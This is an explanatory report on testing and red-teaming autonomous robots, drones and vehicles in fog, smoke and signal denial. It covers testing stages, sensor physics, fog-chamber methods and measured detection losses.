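# Realistic urban testing and red-teaming of autonomous systems under fog, smoke and signal denial

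## Autonomous systems and the stages of testing them

An autonomous system is a vehicle, drone or robot that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without continuous human control. Self-driving taxis are the best-known kind; others carry food along sidewalks, inspect bridges from the air or search damaged buildings. A system that works well in clear air with good radio reception can still fail in a city when fog or smoke hides objects from its sensors, interference corrupts satellite navigation, or mobile networks go down. Realistic urban testing deliberately exposes a system to such conditions, either on real streets or at a testbed, a site or installation where engineers choose the conditions and measure the system's behaviour. In the part of this work called red-teaming, a group of people plays the opponent and searches for conditions that make the system fail.

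### One delivery robot, from sensing to action

The sidewalk delivery robot is a convenient example because it is slow, fairly simple and already common. Serve Robotics, an American company that delivers restaurant meals, had more than 2,000 of them at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to US regulators. Its competitor Starship Technologies has made more than nine million deliveries worldwide, according to *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025).

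When one of these robots reaches a street corner, its sensors scan the scene many times a second, and software identifies features such as the kerb, a parked van, a pedestrian and a red light. Engineers call this step perception. Meanwhile, the robot works out where it is, which is called localization, by combining satellite positions with measurements of its own motion and often a stored map. It then predicts where the pedestrian and the cars will be over the next few seconds, because someone may step into a path that is clear now. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into commands for the motors and brakes. The cycle repeats for as long as the robot moves. Serve's current model can reach 11 miles per hour, or about 5 metres per second. At that speed, it travels about two and a half metres during a half-second delay at any step.

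Drones follow nearly the same chain. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical autonomous drone into modules for perception, localization, planning, control and communication with the ground.

Errors travel down this chain. If fog droplets reflect enough laser light, perception may report a solid object where there is only air. The planner then stops the robot in the middle of the crossing. Testing only the planner and the brakes would not reveal the fault, because both worked correctly.

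Several of the robot's inputs come from outside it, and the robot has no power over whether they arrive:

- Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, broadcast faint radio signals from which a receiver computes its position and the time.
- A control link lets a person watch the robot and send it commands. Serve's supervisors follow the fleet over video and help at some intersections, or when a robot cannot get past an obstacle.
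- The mobile network usually carries that control link, along with delivery orders and map updates. Drones may use a separate radio link.
- Traffic lights tell the robot when it may cross. Serve's robots recognise them by camera, so anything that hides the lamp removes the signal.

Signal denial is the loss or corruption of the radio signals among these. The signals depend on each other. The research robot in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), which collected data on a Stockholm campus, carries a type of GNSS receiver that needs corrections from a fixed reference station to reach centimetre accuracy. Robots commonly get such corrections over the mobile network, so a dead phone mast can also make their satellite positioning less accurate.

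A test in good conditions can hide how much a robot depends on one of these inputs. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong et al., 2025) simulated a commercial delivery robot on a sidewalk network 200 metres square and tested each navigation method on 100 deliveries. Two versions of the same classical navigation software differed in how they found their position: one used GPS, and the other matched its surroundings to a prebuilt map. The GPS version completed 46% of deliveries on time and with the food intact, and the map version completed 43%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 runs each. But the two should behave very differently in bad conditions. Only the GPS version would lose its position if satellite signals were cut off, while smoke would leave the map version with less to match against its map.

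### What the sensors measure

A camera records visible light. It captures colour, lettering and fine detail, but it needs light and a clear view. A single camera does not measure distance directly.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and uses these measurements to map its surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark, but obscurants (fog, smoke, dust and other airborne matter that hides objects from sensors) weaken its pulses and can cause false reflections.

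Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, which pass through most fog and smoke far more easily than light. It also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes. Its picture is coarser than lidar's, however, and metal surfaces can clutter it.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off as infrared radiation. People and running engines stand out at night and often through smoke, but a bollard about as cold as the wall behind it may barely show.

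An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. It needs no external input, so it remains useful when all other sensors and signals have failed. But it supports only dead reckoning, which estimates position from measured motion alone, with errors that grow over time.

Few autonomous machines carry every type of sensor. Serve says its robots' sensors include lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors (which time echoes of sound over short distances), and argues that mixing types makes the robots more reliable. This is true only if the types fail under different conditions. Cameras and lidar both depend on light passing through the air, so thick smoke can make both fail at once.

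### Where a system may operate, and what it does when it cannot

A developer's claim that a robot works is limited to its operational design domain, the places, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from J3016, the standard vocabulary of the engineering body SAE, and adds that the limits may be environmental, geographical or tied to the time of day. For the delivery robot, the domain might include sidewalks in six named districts, dry or wet but without snow, with a working mobile connection. Weather limits are much harder to define than district boundaries, because there is no exact point at which "light fog" begins or ends.

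Under guidance from the University of York, developers who have set a vehicle's operating limits should also demonstrate that it is safe within them, that it detects when conditions fall outside them, and that it then reaches a safe state. Detection is the hard part in fog or under interference, because the vehicle has to use its own sensing to judge how good that sensing is.

A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer operate normally. According to Standardland's *fallback* entry, the triggers in road-vehicle standards are leaving the operational design domain or a failure in the driving system that affects its performance. The aim is to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes as a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. For a sidewalk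 robot, this usually means stopping, ideally clear of any road crossing. A drone has fewer good options. It can hover until its battery runs low, land on whatever is below, or fly home, which requires it to determine its position.

Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if power, electronics or computing fails. A robot can receive a false satellite position while every component is working, and in that case the brake will not engage.

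### The stages of testing

Developers test autonomous systems in stages, from a purely virtual street to a real one. The table lists six stages, though companies draw the boundaries between them in different places.

| Stage | What testers control | What is real | Where the cost lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Everything: streets, weather, traffic, signals | The system's software | Computing time; building and checking the models |
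| Hardware-in-the-loop | The inputs fed to the equipment | Software, onboard computer, sometimes receivers or sensors | Test benches and integration work |
| Chamber | Fog or smoke density, light, or radio signals | Sensors, and the air or radio waves that reach them | The facility, and preparation between runs |
| Closed course | Layout, timing, other road users; rarely the weather | The whole machine on real ground | Land, vehicles, crew, waiting for conditions |
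| Supervised field trial | Route, hours, level of supervision | The street and the public in it | Staff, permits, some risk to bystanders |
| Deployment | Operating area and software version | Everything | Monitoring, and harm when something goes wrong |

Simulation costs the least per run of any testing stage, and it is the only one where collisions can't hurt anyone. Simulators vary widely in how much they model. A high-fidelity simulator generates artificial sensor data and models the physics of the vehicle. A low-fidelity one skips the sensors, gives the software the true position of every object, and moves the vehicle by simplified equations. In *SimFusion* (2026), the low-fidelity version ran 1.8 times faster for an emergency-braking system and 4 times faster for another driving system, but it could change whether a scenario counted as safe or unsafe. The simplification matters even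 more for the conditions in this report. A simulator that supplies true positions has no sensors for fog to affect, so no number of runs can show how the system would perform in fog.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds simulated inputs to real equipment. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for drones, in which the real flight controller and onboard computer run as they would in the air while a simulator supplies the surroundings. This exposes delays, electrical noise and faulty interfaces that don't exist in pure software. Engineers can also use this method to feed chosen signals to a navigation receiver through a cable, so no signals leave the laboratory.

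Chamber tests expose the actual sensors to physical conditions. Some chambers hold fog or smoke, and others keep radio waves in or out. This category also includes small indoor arenas. One at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which Jiang and colleagues cite, measures 7 by 7 by 4 metres and tracks a drone with 16 motion-capture cameras. The cameras provide ground truth, an independent and more accurate measurement against which testers score the drone's own estimate of its position. A 7-metre space is too short for testing how far a sensor can see down a foggy avenue.

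A closed course, which the car industry calls a proving ground, gives the machine room to move, with actors or dummies in place of the public. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) rates data from closed courses as highly realistic, but says that testers cannot replicate the environmental conditions. This weakness matters a lot for tests in fog, because the fog will be different if the test is repeated the next day.

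Field trials test a system on real streets, but they are a slow way to find rare failures. Jiang and colleagues cite figures for Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose cars covered over a million kilometres in 2020 and averaged 48,000 kilometres between disengagements, when a human takes over from the automated system. This is roughly 21 disengagements per million kilometres. If one kilometre in a hundred had been driven in dense fog, and fog had caused no more trouble than other weather, about 0.2 of those disengagements would be expected to occur in fog. Waymo's systems have changed a great deal since then, but the same arithmetic applies to any field trial that relies on encountering rare conditions by chance.

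Deployment is also a stage of testing. Serve trains new versions of its software on unusual situations that its working fleet encounters each day.

Companies do not always go through these stages in order. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies working on automated driving, in six countries. The interviewees described returning to earlier stages as the software changed, and choosing a stage by the evidence they needed from it. Nine people, seven of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, are not a representative sample of the industry, and the researchers did not observe any testing. Testing elsewhere may be less thorough. According to Jiang and colleagues, many commercial drone developers still rely heavily on real flights alone, because they lack the time or equipment for earlier stages. Academic work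 leans towards simulation. Of the 247 papers on robot testing reviewed in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), 43 focused on testing in simulation and 13 on testing in the real world.

### Checking a requirement and looking for a failure

Engineers can use any of these stages for two different purposes. The first is conformance testing, which checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. Chur and colleagues divide a test case into the state before the test, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. Their running example is a restaurant robot that must not exceed 0.8 metres per second. Anyone who can measure the robot's speed in a restaurant can run this test, and two laboratories should get the same result.

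In a red-team exercise, the team looks for conditions that make the robot break a requirement, which may be as broad as "do not hit anyone". For example, neither fog nor a lost phone signal might cause a problem alone, but together they might leave the robot waiting in the road for a supervisor who cannot see it. A successful exercise identifies a failure mode, which is a distinct way in which the system goes wrong, with its cause and effect.

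A pass in a conformance test shows that the robot can handle the tested conditions, but little beyond them. If a red team finds no failures, the robot may be good, or the team may have lacked time or ideas. If the team makes the robot fail in 10 of 40 attempts, that rate doesn't estimate how often it would fail on the street, because the team chose attempts that were likely to cause failures. Once the developer has fixed a failure found by a red team, the same conditions make a good conformance test for every later version.

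Regulators of road vehicles have moved away from relying on fixed tests alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the United Nations rules on automated driving said the drafts rely more on a safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* treats it as the centre of the new approach. UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.

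### Control against realism

Credible testing is difficult because the more closely a test resembles real use, the harder it is to tell what caused a failure. Suppose the delivery robot clips a bollard during a foggy field trial. The fog may have hidden the bollard from the lidar, but the lens was also wet, the satellite position had jumped near a tall building, and the video link to the supervisor had frozen a minute earlier. The failure is relevant because it happened on the kind of street where the robot will work, but the testers can't tell which of these problems caused it. One of the testers whom Song and colleagues interviewed described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that no one can reproduce, even with several teams and suppliers investigating.

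In a chamber, the same engineers could hold everything else fixed and thicken the fog step by step until the lidar stopped detecting the bollard. They would then know the cause and the density at which it takes effect, but not whether that density ever occurs on the robot's route or whether the wet lens would have caused the collision first. Testers often have to trade some of the control that lets them identify a cause for the realism that makes a result relevant, or the reverse.

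More money can ease the trade-off between realism and control, but it can't remove it. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of testbeds for connected and automated vehicles, notes that more realistic set-ups are usually more expensive. A well-funded team can put extra instruments on a real street, or build a test street where it can switch the fog and the phone network on and off separately. It still has to decide which conditions to hold fixed, even though all of them vary in a real city.

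## How fog, smoke and dust degrade sensors and are reproduced for tests

Engineers need to measure how thick the fog in a test chamber is when a lidar stops detecting an object such as a bollard. Most test sites use meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a light beam to 5% of its original strength. The physics behind this measure also predicts most of fog's effects on cameras and lidar.

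### Extinction and visibility

Fog droplets scatter light out of a beam, and dark smoke particles absorb some of it as well. The extinction coefficient, σ, covers both losses. It is the fraction of the light that disappears per metre, measured over a very short stretch of air. Each metre removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so a beam that starts with strength *I₀* has, after a distance *d*, the strength

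*I(d)* = *I₀* e^(−σ*d*)

The meteorological optical range, which engineers usually call visibility, is the distance at which 5% of a light beam's original intensity remains. It equals ln 20 / σ, or about 3/σ, where σ is the extinction coefficient.

When visibility is 50 metres, the extinction coefficient σ is about 0.06 per metre. An object 40 metres away then keeps e^(−2.4), or about 9%, of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse travels to the object and back, so the exponent doubles and the echo returns with e^(−4.8), or about 0.8%, of its clear-air strength. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers those 40 metres in under three seconds.

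| Visibility | σ (per metre) | Contrast left in a camera image at 40 m | Lidar echo from 40 m, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.015 | 55% | 30% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 25 m | 0.12 | 0.8% | 0.007% |

Halving the visibility squares the fraction of light that gets through, so a modest change in the weather can take a sensor from slightly impaired to useless. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain* (Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues, 2018) describes a French road standard in which fog starts at 400 metres and the densest class covers everything under 50 metres. By the table's figures, detecting an object 40 metres away with lidar ranges from "difficult" to "hopeless" in that class.

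### Cameras and lidar in fog

Fog doesn't simply darken a picture. While the droplets scatter light from the object out of the camera's view, they also scatter daylight or headlight into it, an effect known as air-light. If the object has brightness *J* and the foggy horizon has brightness *A*, the camera records

*J* e^(−σ*d*) + *A* (1 − e^(−σ*d*))

A dark bollard of brightness 10 stands beside a wall of brightness 30, both 40 metres from a camera, under a sky of brightness 100. In 50-metre visibility, the camera records the bollard at about 92 and the wall at about 94. The image is bright, but the difference between them has shrunk from 20 to less than 2. Sensor noise can easily hide a difference that small, and increasing the exposure doesn't help.

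In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) measured how fog affects camera images, using a fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand run by the French public research agency Cerema. They moved three panels, reflecting 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a test car with its high beams on. As the fog thickened, the pale panel grew darker and the dark panel grew brighter. In a separate scene with pedestrian dummies and road signs, at 30 to 40 metres' visibility, only retroreflective objects such as a construction sign remained visible to the ordinary camera. When an oncoming car had its high beams on, the glare hid everything in front of that car and close to it, even in thinner fog with 50 to 60 metres' visibility.

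The same tests included a gated camera, which fires a laser flash and opens its shutter only after light could have reached a chosen distance and returned. With a delay of 90 nanoseconds, it records nothing nearer than 13.5 metres, so the image excludes light scattered back by the nearest fog. It showed the pedestrian dummies at the far end of the chamber in fog where the ordinary camera had lost them. Gating removes the glare, but the fog still weakens the light on its way out and back.

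Fog causes the same two problems for lidar. It weakens the echo from the target and sends unwanted light back to the receiver. How much weakening the lidar can tolerate depends on the target. Suppose that in clear air a reflective sign returns an echo 1,000 times as strong as the faintest the receiver can detect, and a dark coat returns one 50 times as strong. If fog cuts both echoes to 0.8% of their clear-air strength, the sign's echo is still 8 times the minimum, but the coat's is only 0.4 times, so the lidar no longer detects the coat.

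Fog droplets just in front of a lidar send unwanted light back to it as a broad, early echo. This echo causes the false objects that can stop the delivery robot in the middle of a crossing. In tests at Cerema, Kutila and colleagues found that fog raised one lidar's signal close to the sensor by a factor of 1.4. Some of their readings put objects up to 80 metres away, although the chamber was only 30 metres long. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) shows with computer-generated fog that the false echo can replace the true one when fog is dense.

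Some lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so they can keep a faint return from a wall behind a stronger one from the fog. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) reports that this produces more points from water as well as from real objects, which software then has to separate. A filter that deletes weak, scattered points will remove much of the fog, but it may also remove real objects that reflect weakly, such as a dark coat.

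More laser power also helps, but only a little, because fog weakens light exponentially with distance. Most lidars on the market when Kutila and colleagues ran their tests used a wavelength of 905 nanometres. Eye-safety rules allow about 20 times more power at 1,550 nanometres. After cancelling out the difference in power, the team found that fog weakened the longer wavelength at least as much, so its whole advantage lies in the extra power. Fog weakens light by a factor of 20 over one visibility distance, and the pulse crosses the fog twice, so in 50-metre visibility the extra power adds at most 25 metres of range. The true gain is smaller because the echo also spreads out as it travels.

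### Why radar and thermal cameras respond differently

Whether a wave gets through depends on the size of the particles compared with its wavelength. The size parameter measures this as π times the particle's diameter divided by the wavelength. When it is far below 1, the wave passes almost undisturbed, but when it is around 1 or above, each particle scatters strongly. The table below gives the size parameter for representative particles. The 2- and 6-micrometre droplets are the averages for the two kinds of fog that Cerema produces, and the smoke particle's size is illustrative of smoke from a fire.

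| Particle diameter | Camera (0.55 µm) | Lidar (0.905 µm) | Thermal camera (10 µm) | 77 GHz radar (3.9 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, 0.3 µm | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| Small fog droplet, 2 µm | 11 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Medium fog droplet, 6 µm | 34 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| Large droplet or dust grain, 40 µm | 228 | 139 | 13 | 0.03 |

Every figure in the radar column is far below 1. *FogDrive* (2026), a driving dataset with artificial fog at three densities, leaves its radar data unaltered because adding fog effects would introduce an error that real radar doesn't have. The argument also holds at higher frequencies. *Measured LWC-Specific Fog Attenuation and Frequency Scaling in Low-THz Channels* (2026) puts the size parameter at 0.067 for the largest droplets in its fog at 160 GHz, about twice the frequency of car radar.

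A radar that is unaffected by fog may still detect objects poorly. Its long wavelength limits its resolution, and it depends on materials that reflect radio waves well. Kutila and colleagues tested a short-range car radar that detected a traffic sign 20 metres away in every kind of weather but never detected the pedestrian target 12 metres away, even in clear air.

Smoke particles are much smaller than the roughly 10-micrometre infrared waves that thermal cameras record, so the waves pass through. *FIReStereo* (2024), a dataset for small drones that was recorded partly using smoke bombs, includes a comparison in which smoke badly degraded the visible-light and lidar data while the thermal images stayed clear. Thermal cameras have less of an advantage in fog, because many fog droplets are about as large as the wavelength or larger, and water also absorbs infrared.

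It is uncertain how much less fog weakens thermal infrared than visible light. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculated that thermal infrared travels much further than visible light in fog that removes half the visible light within a metre, which is a visibility of about 4 metres by the formula above. The result depends on the droplet sizes used in the calculation, and the advantage would shrink in fog with larger droplets. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, tested its products in a fog chamber at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The company's engineering director said they could detect and classify pedestrians in "most fog", according to Sandia's *Sandia fog facility enables technology testing, foundational research*. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, given without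 detection rates.

A wet lens can cancel the benefit of a thermal camera. Thermal infrared barely penetrates liquid water, so a film of condensation that would only blur an ordinary camera's image can block nearly all of a thermal camera's view.

Dust varies more than smoke or fog. Fine suspended dust affects a thermal camera somewhat like smoke does, while coarse grains thrown up by wheels or rotors block both thermal infrared and visible light. Test engineers have given dust less attention than fog. Northrop, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tested lidar in fog and snow for Minnesota's transport department, and in *Can Automated Vehicles "See" in Minnesota?* they recommended that future projects consider dust from the state's grain harvest.

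### How a fog chamber works

A fog chamber is a long sealed room lined with nozzles. At Cerema, pumps force water through the nozzles at high pressure, which breaks it into droplets about as small as those of natural fog. The chamber is 30 metres long, with a dark tunnel for night tests and a greenhouse section for daylight tests. Its operators can produce one droplet mixture that imitates radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools on a clear night, and another that imitates advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface.

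Sandia's chamber, built in 2014, is 180 feet (55 metres) long and 10 feet (3 metres) wide and high, with plastic sheeting to hold the fog in. Its 64 nozzles spray salt water, and the dissolved salt slows the evaporation of the droplets. Operators can run the nozzles in three separate sections. NASA researchers have used the chamber to test how well commercial sensors detect a stationary drone inside it.

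The CARISSMA test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has a larger fog area, 65 metres long and 12 metres wide, with visibility as low as 10 metres, according to *Fog system*, a description by THI, the technical university that runs the centre. Cars can drive through the fog, and an indoor positioning system supplies ground truth for the vehicle and for moving targets. Fog also forms beneath the hall's rain system, so testers can combine the two.

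Testers start with a run in clear air because they compare every later measurement with it. They place targets at known distances, such as crash-test dummies, signs, a parked car, or panels that reflect a known share of the light at all the wavelengths under test. Then they fill the room with fog and measure visibility with a transmissometer, which consists of a lamp and a light detector a fixed distance apart. If 55% of the light reaches a detector 10 metres from the lamp, visibility is 50 metres.

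The method works best in thick fog. Over the same 10 metres, fog with 300-metre visibility lets through 90.5% of the light, and fog with 400-metre visibility lets through 92.8%. An error of two percentage points, perhaps from a slightly dirty lens, is enough to confuse the two.

The operators can then keep topping up the spray to hold visibility steady, which gives many sensor readings under one condition, or stop spraying and let the droplets evaporate. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes tests at Cerema in which visibility rose from about 10 metres to more than 300 as the fog cleared. One such run covers the whole range and shows at what density a lidar recovers its target, but it allows only a short time at each density. The droplet sizes also change as the fog evaporates, so an engineer can't attribute every change in the sensor's readings to visibility alone.

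Visibility alone doesn't reveal droplet size, so the larger chambers also measure it, usually by how the droplets scatter a laser beam. Sandia National Laboratories' *Fog Chamber* (2022) also lists a transmissometer that works in green light, the 1,550-nanometre infrared used by some lidars, and thermal infrared at 9.68 micrometres. The extra wavelengths are useful because two fogs with the same visibility in green light can let through different amounts of thermal infrared if one has larger droplets.

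*Experimental Characterization and Dynamic Modeling of THz Channels Under Fog Conditions* (2025) reports that fog in a small chamber can build up faster than a droplet sizer can track. The researchers moved to a room 5.5 metres long, where the fog changed more gradually. The 2026 study of fog at up to 160 GHz used the same model of sizer and kept only readings in which droplets blocked between 3% and 60% of the sizer's beam, the range its manufacturer recommends.

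When everything works, tests in artificial fog can be repeated. Sandia's researchers say they can generate similar fog on different days, so a developer can change a lidar's software and run the same test again. Bijelic and colleagues covered four bands of visibility between 10 and 60 metres, each with both droplet mixtures. Collecting the same data outdoors would mean waiting for all eight conditions to occur naturally.

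### Detection losses measured in artificial fog

Kutila and colleagues tested two commercial lidars, an Ibeo Lux and a Velodyne Puck, against a row of targets at Cerema, and scored each by the share of expected points it returned. The table gives the lidars' scores for a pedestrian target and a traffic sign, alongside those of a Continental 24 GHz radar.

| Target and sensor | Clear air | Visibility 40 m | Visibility 15 m |
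|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 12 m, Ibeo lidar | 90–100% of points | On and off | Not detected |
| Pedestrian at 12 m, Velodyne lidar | 70% of points | On and off | Not detected |
| Pedestrian at 12 m, radar | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Sign at 20 m, Ibeo lidar | 90–100% of points | Not detected | Not detected |
| Sign at 20 m, Velodyne lidar | On and off | Not detected | On and off |
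| Sign at 20 m, radar | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |

The formula predicts this pattern well. In 40-metre visibility, a lidar echo from 12 metres keeps about 17% of its strength, and in 15-metre visibility about 0.8%. Oddly, the Velodyne lost the sign in the lighter fog and partly recovered it in the denser fog. With so few readings, a handful of fog echoes in roughly the right place could produce that result. The sensors also date from 2017, and newer ones have more power and better processing.

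Northrop and colleagues obtained a far better result with a newer lidar working at 1,550 nanometres. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Evaluating weather's effects on the accuracy of automated vehicles* (2022) describes how they placed it in the middle of a fog chamber, aimed it at a fixed target and generated plumes of moisture at precise intervals. The lidar still measured the distance to its target to within 5 centimetres when visibility was under 6 metres. The strength of the echo had a correlation of 0.98 with the reading of a separate visibility sensor, so a lidar aimed at a known target could also be used to measure visibility in fog.

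The two results are compatible because visibility only partly describes a fog test. At 6-metre visibility, a target 3 metres away returns 5% of its clear-air echo, and one 6 metres away returns 0.25%. A claim that a lidar "works in 6-metre visibility" needs to include the target's distance and reflectivity.

Losses in perception also affect localization. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a test in which a small ground robot drove through outdoor smoke from generators. A lidar-based method of tracking the robot's position failed at once and ended with an error of 12.8 metres, compared with 0.55 metres for the paper's own method, which adds radar. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) reports the same dependence on radar in a smoke-filled tunnel.

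### Saranga, a drone that navigates by sound

Fog barely affects sound over short distances, so a drone can detect obstacles by listening for echoes, as bats do in the dark. *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that does this. It measures 16 centimetres diagonally between motors, weighs 460 grams and costs about 400 dollars. Two ultrasound sensors at the front emit short chirps, and the difference in an echo's arrival time at the two sensors gives the direction of the obstacle. The sensors together use 1.2 milliwatts, while car-style radar and lidar use watts.

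The propellers drown out the echoes. The team put a foam shield between the propellers and the sensors, and trained a neural network, called Saranga, to pick out echoes from noise. The network takes in the last 32 measurements, which cover about 0.8 seconds, because a real obstacle, unlike random noise, leaves a consistent trace over that time.

For the fog trial, the researchers placed boxes in a netted indoor space 11 metres long and ran two fog machines until cameras could see less than 0.75 metres. The drone cleared the course without a collision in 18 of 20 flights. It succeeded in 16 of 22 flights on a harder course that combined darkness, fog and artificial snow and also required it to climb and descend. In a separate test, the team placed a box one metre from several common sensors in the same machine fog. A depth-sensing camera failed, a lidar lost accuracy, and radar and ultrasound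 kept working.

The 90% success rate doesn't measure the effect of fog, because the drone succeeded in about 70% of its flights in clear air on a more cluttered course. The layout of the boxes mattered more than the air. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute the failures with boxes mainly to the boxes' corners, which deflect sound away from the drone, and found no measurable effect of fog or snow on the ultrasound. The 0.75-metre figure describes what cameras could make out, not a transmissometer reading that others could match in a chamber.

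Ultrasound also has a very short range. The system detects echoes from up to 1.66 metres away, and the drone flew at 2 metres per second at most. Even in clear air, its success rate on a sparse course fell from 100% at 1 metre per second to 73% at 2. With that range, the delivery robot would have a third of a second to react at its top speed of 5 metres per second. The range may be enough for a small drone moving slowly through a smoke-filled building, but on a road it would only help with parking.

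### Worn and dirty sensors

Most fog tests begin with a clean sensor in good condition, but vehicles in use have scratched lenses and repaired bumpers. The average American car was 12.1 years old in 2021. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of lasting damage, though not fog, for the US Department of Transportation's road-safety regulator.

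The researchers fitted a car with two cameras, five radars and four lidars, and used precise satellite positioning as ground truth. They placed samples of damage in front of the sensors, each at three levels of severity, and drove the car at and around a target car. Sandblasted plastic simulated years of pitting and scratching, silicone sealant simulated tree sap, and patches of filler and mesh simulated a badly repaired bumper in front of a radar. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned. Sandblasting degraded the cameras and lidars. Sealant did less harm, and in some runs it seemed to strengthen the return by acting as a lens.

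In some runs, the damaged sensors gave more consistent measurements than the clean ones. Stowe and colleagues think the damage removed the weak returns and left only those from the most prominent parts of the target car. A test that scored sensors by consistency alone would have ranked the damaged sensors above the clean ones in those runs.

The team also tested complete cars, whose responses ranged from no change to switching off a feature. Several manufacturers had told the researchers that their cars disable driver assistance when a self-check finds a degraded sensor. This is acceptable when a driver is holding the wheel, but a robot or driverless taxi needs a fallback that still works with the degraded sensor.

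Uniform wear on a sensor window would shorten a lidar's range less in dense fog than in clear air. If a worn window lets through 70% of the light each way, a lidar echo keeps 49% of its strength. In clear air, where the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, a range of 40 metres would drop to 28. In fog with 50-metre visibility, a lidar that could just reach 40 metres would drop only to about 36, because the fog already removes so much light with each metre. Water drops on the window also distort the image and scatter light straight back into the sensor.

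### How artificial fog and smoke differ from the natural kind

Chamber fog is made of real water droplets, whose sizes can be measured. *Fog classification by their droplet size distributions*, by Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin, compares the droplets at Cerema with published measurements of natural fogs. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) draws on rain and fog data that include measurements of droplet size, wind and visibility. It also compares the artificial rain from sprinklers with real rain and with a standard formula for raindrop sizes.

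Such a comparison is limited by how well the natural fog is understood. The French weather researchers Mazoyer, Burnet and Denjean write in *Experimental study on the evolution of droplet size distribution* (2022) that how droplet sizes change over the life of a fog "remains poorly understood". A chamber can therefore closely match published measurements of a fog without representing the fog on a particular street at a particular time.

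For an ordinary camera, the mismatch in droplet size may not matter much. Bijelic and colleagues found that both of Cerema's droplet mixtures reduced contrast about equally at the same visibility, within measurement error. Visibility is measured in visible light, so it already accounts for the light a camera detects. A thermal camera is far more sensitive to droplet size, so a good result in a fine artificial mist might not carry over to a coarse sea fog.

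Stage fog is less realistic. Fog machines typically heat a mixture of water and glycol, or a light oil, into a vapour that condenses into a fine mist. The mist scatters light well and lingers, so it suits lidar tests. But unlike smoke from a fire, it has no soot to absorb light, no hot gas to glow in a thermal image and no heat to carry it to the ceiling. A robot that passes a test in stage fog has shown that it can cope with scattered light, but not that its thermal camera could find a person in front of a burning wall.

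One advantage of stage machines is that they easily make patchy fog. Chambers are meant to fill evenly, because uneven fog would spoil the measurement of visibility. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset, used a stage machine to put clouds of fog between the sensor and parked vehicles, so that parts of a vehicle disappeared while others stayed visible. Steam from a street grating or exhaust on a cold morning hides parts of objects from a robot's sensors in the same way.

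A single visibility figure can't describe patchy fog, so *Fog-FWL* grades each sequence by the strength of the lidar echoes from vehicles, as a percentage of their strength in clear air. Sequences at 70% or more are easy, those from 40% to 70% are moderate, and those below 40% are hard. In even fog, an object 40 metres away would reach the "hard" grade at a visibility of about 260 metres, which isn't particularly thick fog. Grades like these rank sequences within one dataset, so an algorithm that handles the "hard" ones may still fail in fog that would be classed as ordinary in a test chamber.

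### What short chambers and low speeds leave out

A pedestrian 12 metres away in 15-metre visibility returns 0.8% of their clear-air lidar echo. An object 40 metres away in 50-metre visibility returns the same fraction, because extinction depends only on distance divided by visibility. A 30-metre chamber can therefore imitate a longer foggy street by using denser fog.

Dense fog in a short chamber only partly imitates thinner fog on a longer stretch of street. In clear air, a large surface at 12 metres returns an echo about 11 times stronger than the same surface at 40 metres, because the light has spread less. A pedestrian at 12 metres also intercepts about 11 times as many laser beams and fills about 11 times as many pixels in a camera. A lidar that barely detects a pedestrian at 12 metres in the chamber would probably miss one at 40 metres on the street, even though the fog removes the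 same share of the light in both places. Bijelic and colleagues suggest using a physical model to extend chamber results to longer distances, and say the chamber's length limited their evaluation. They also could not run their gated camera's laser at full peak power over so short a distance.

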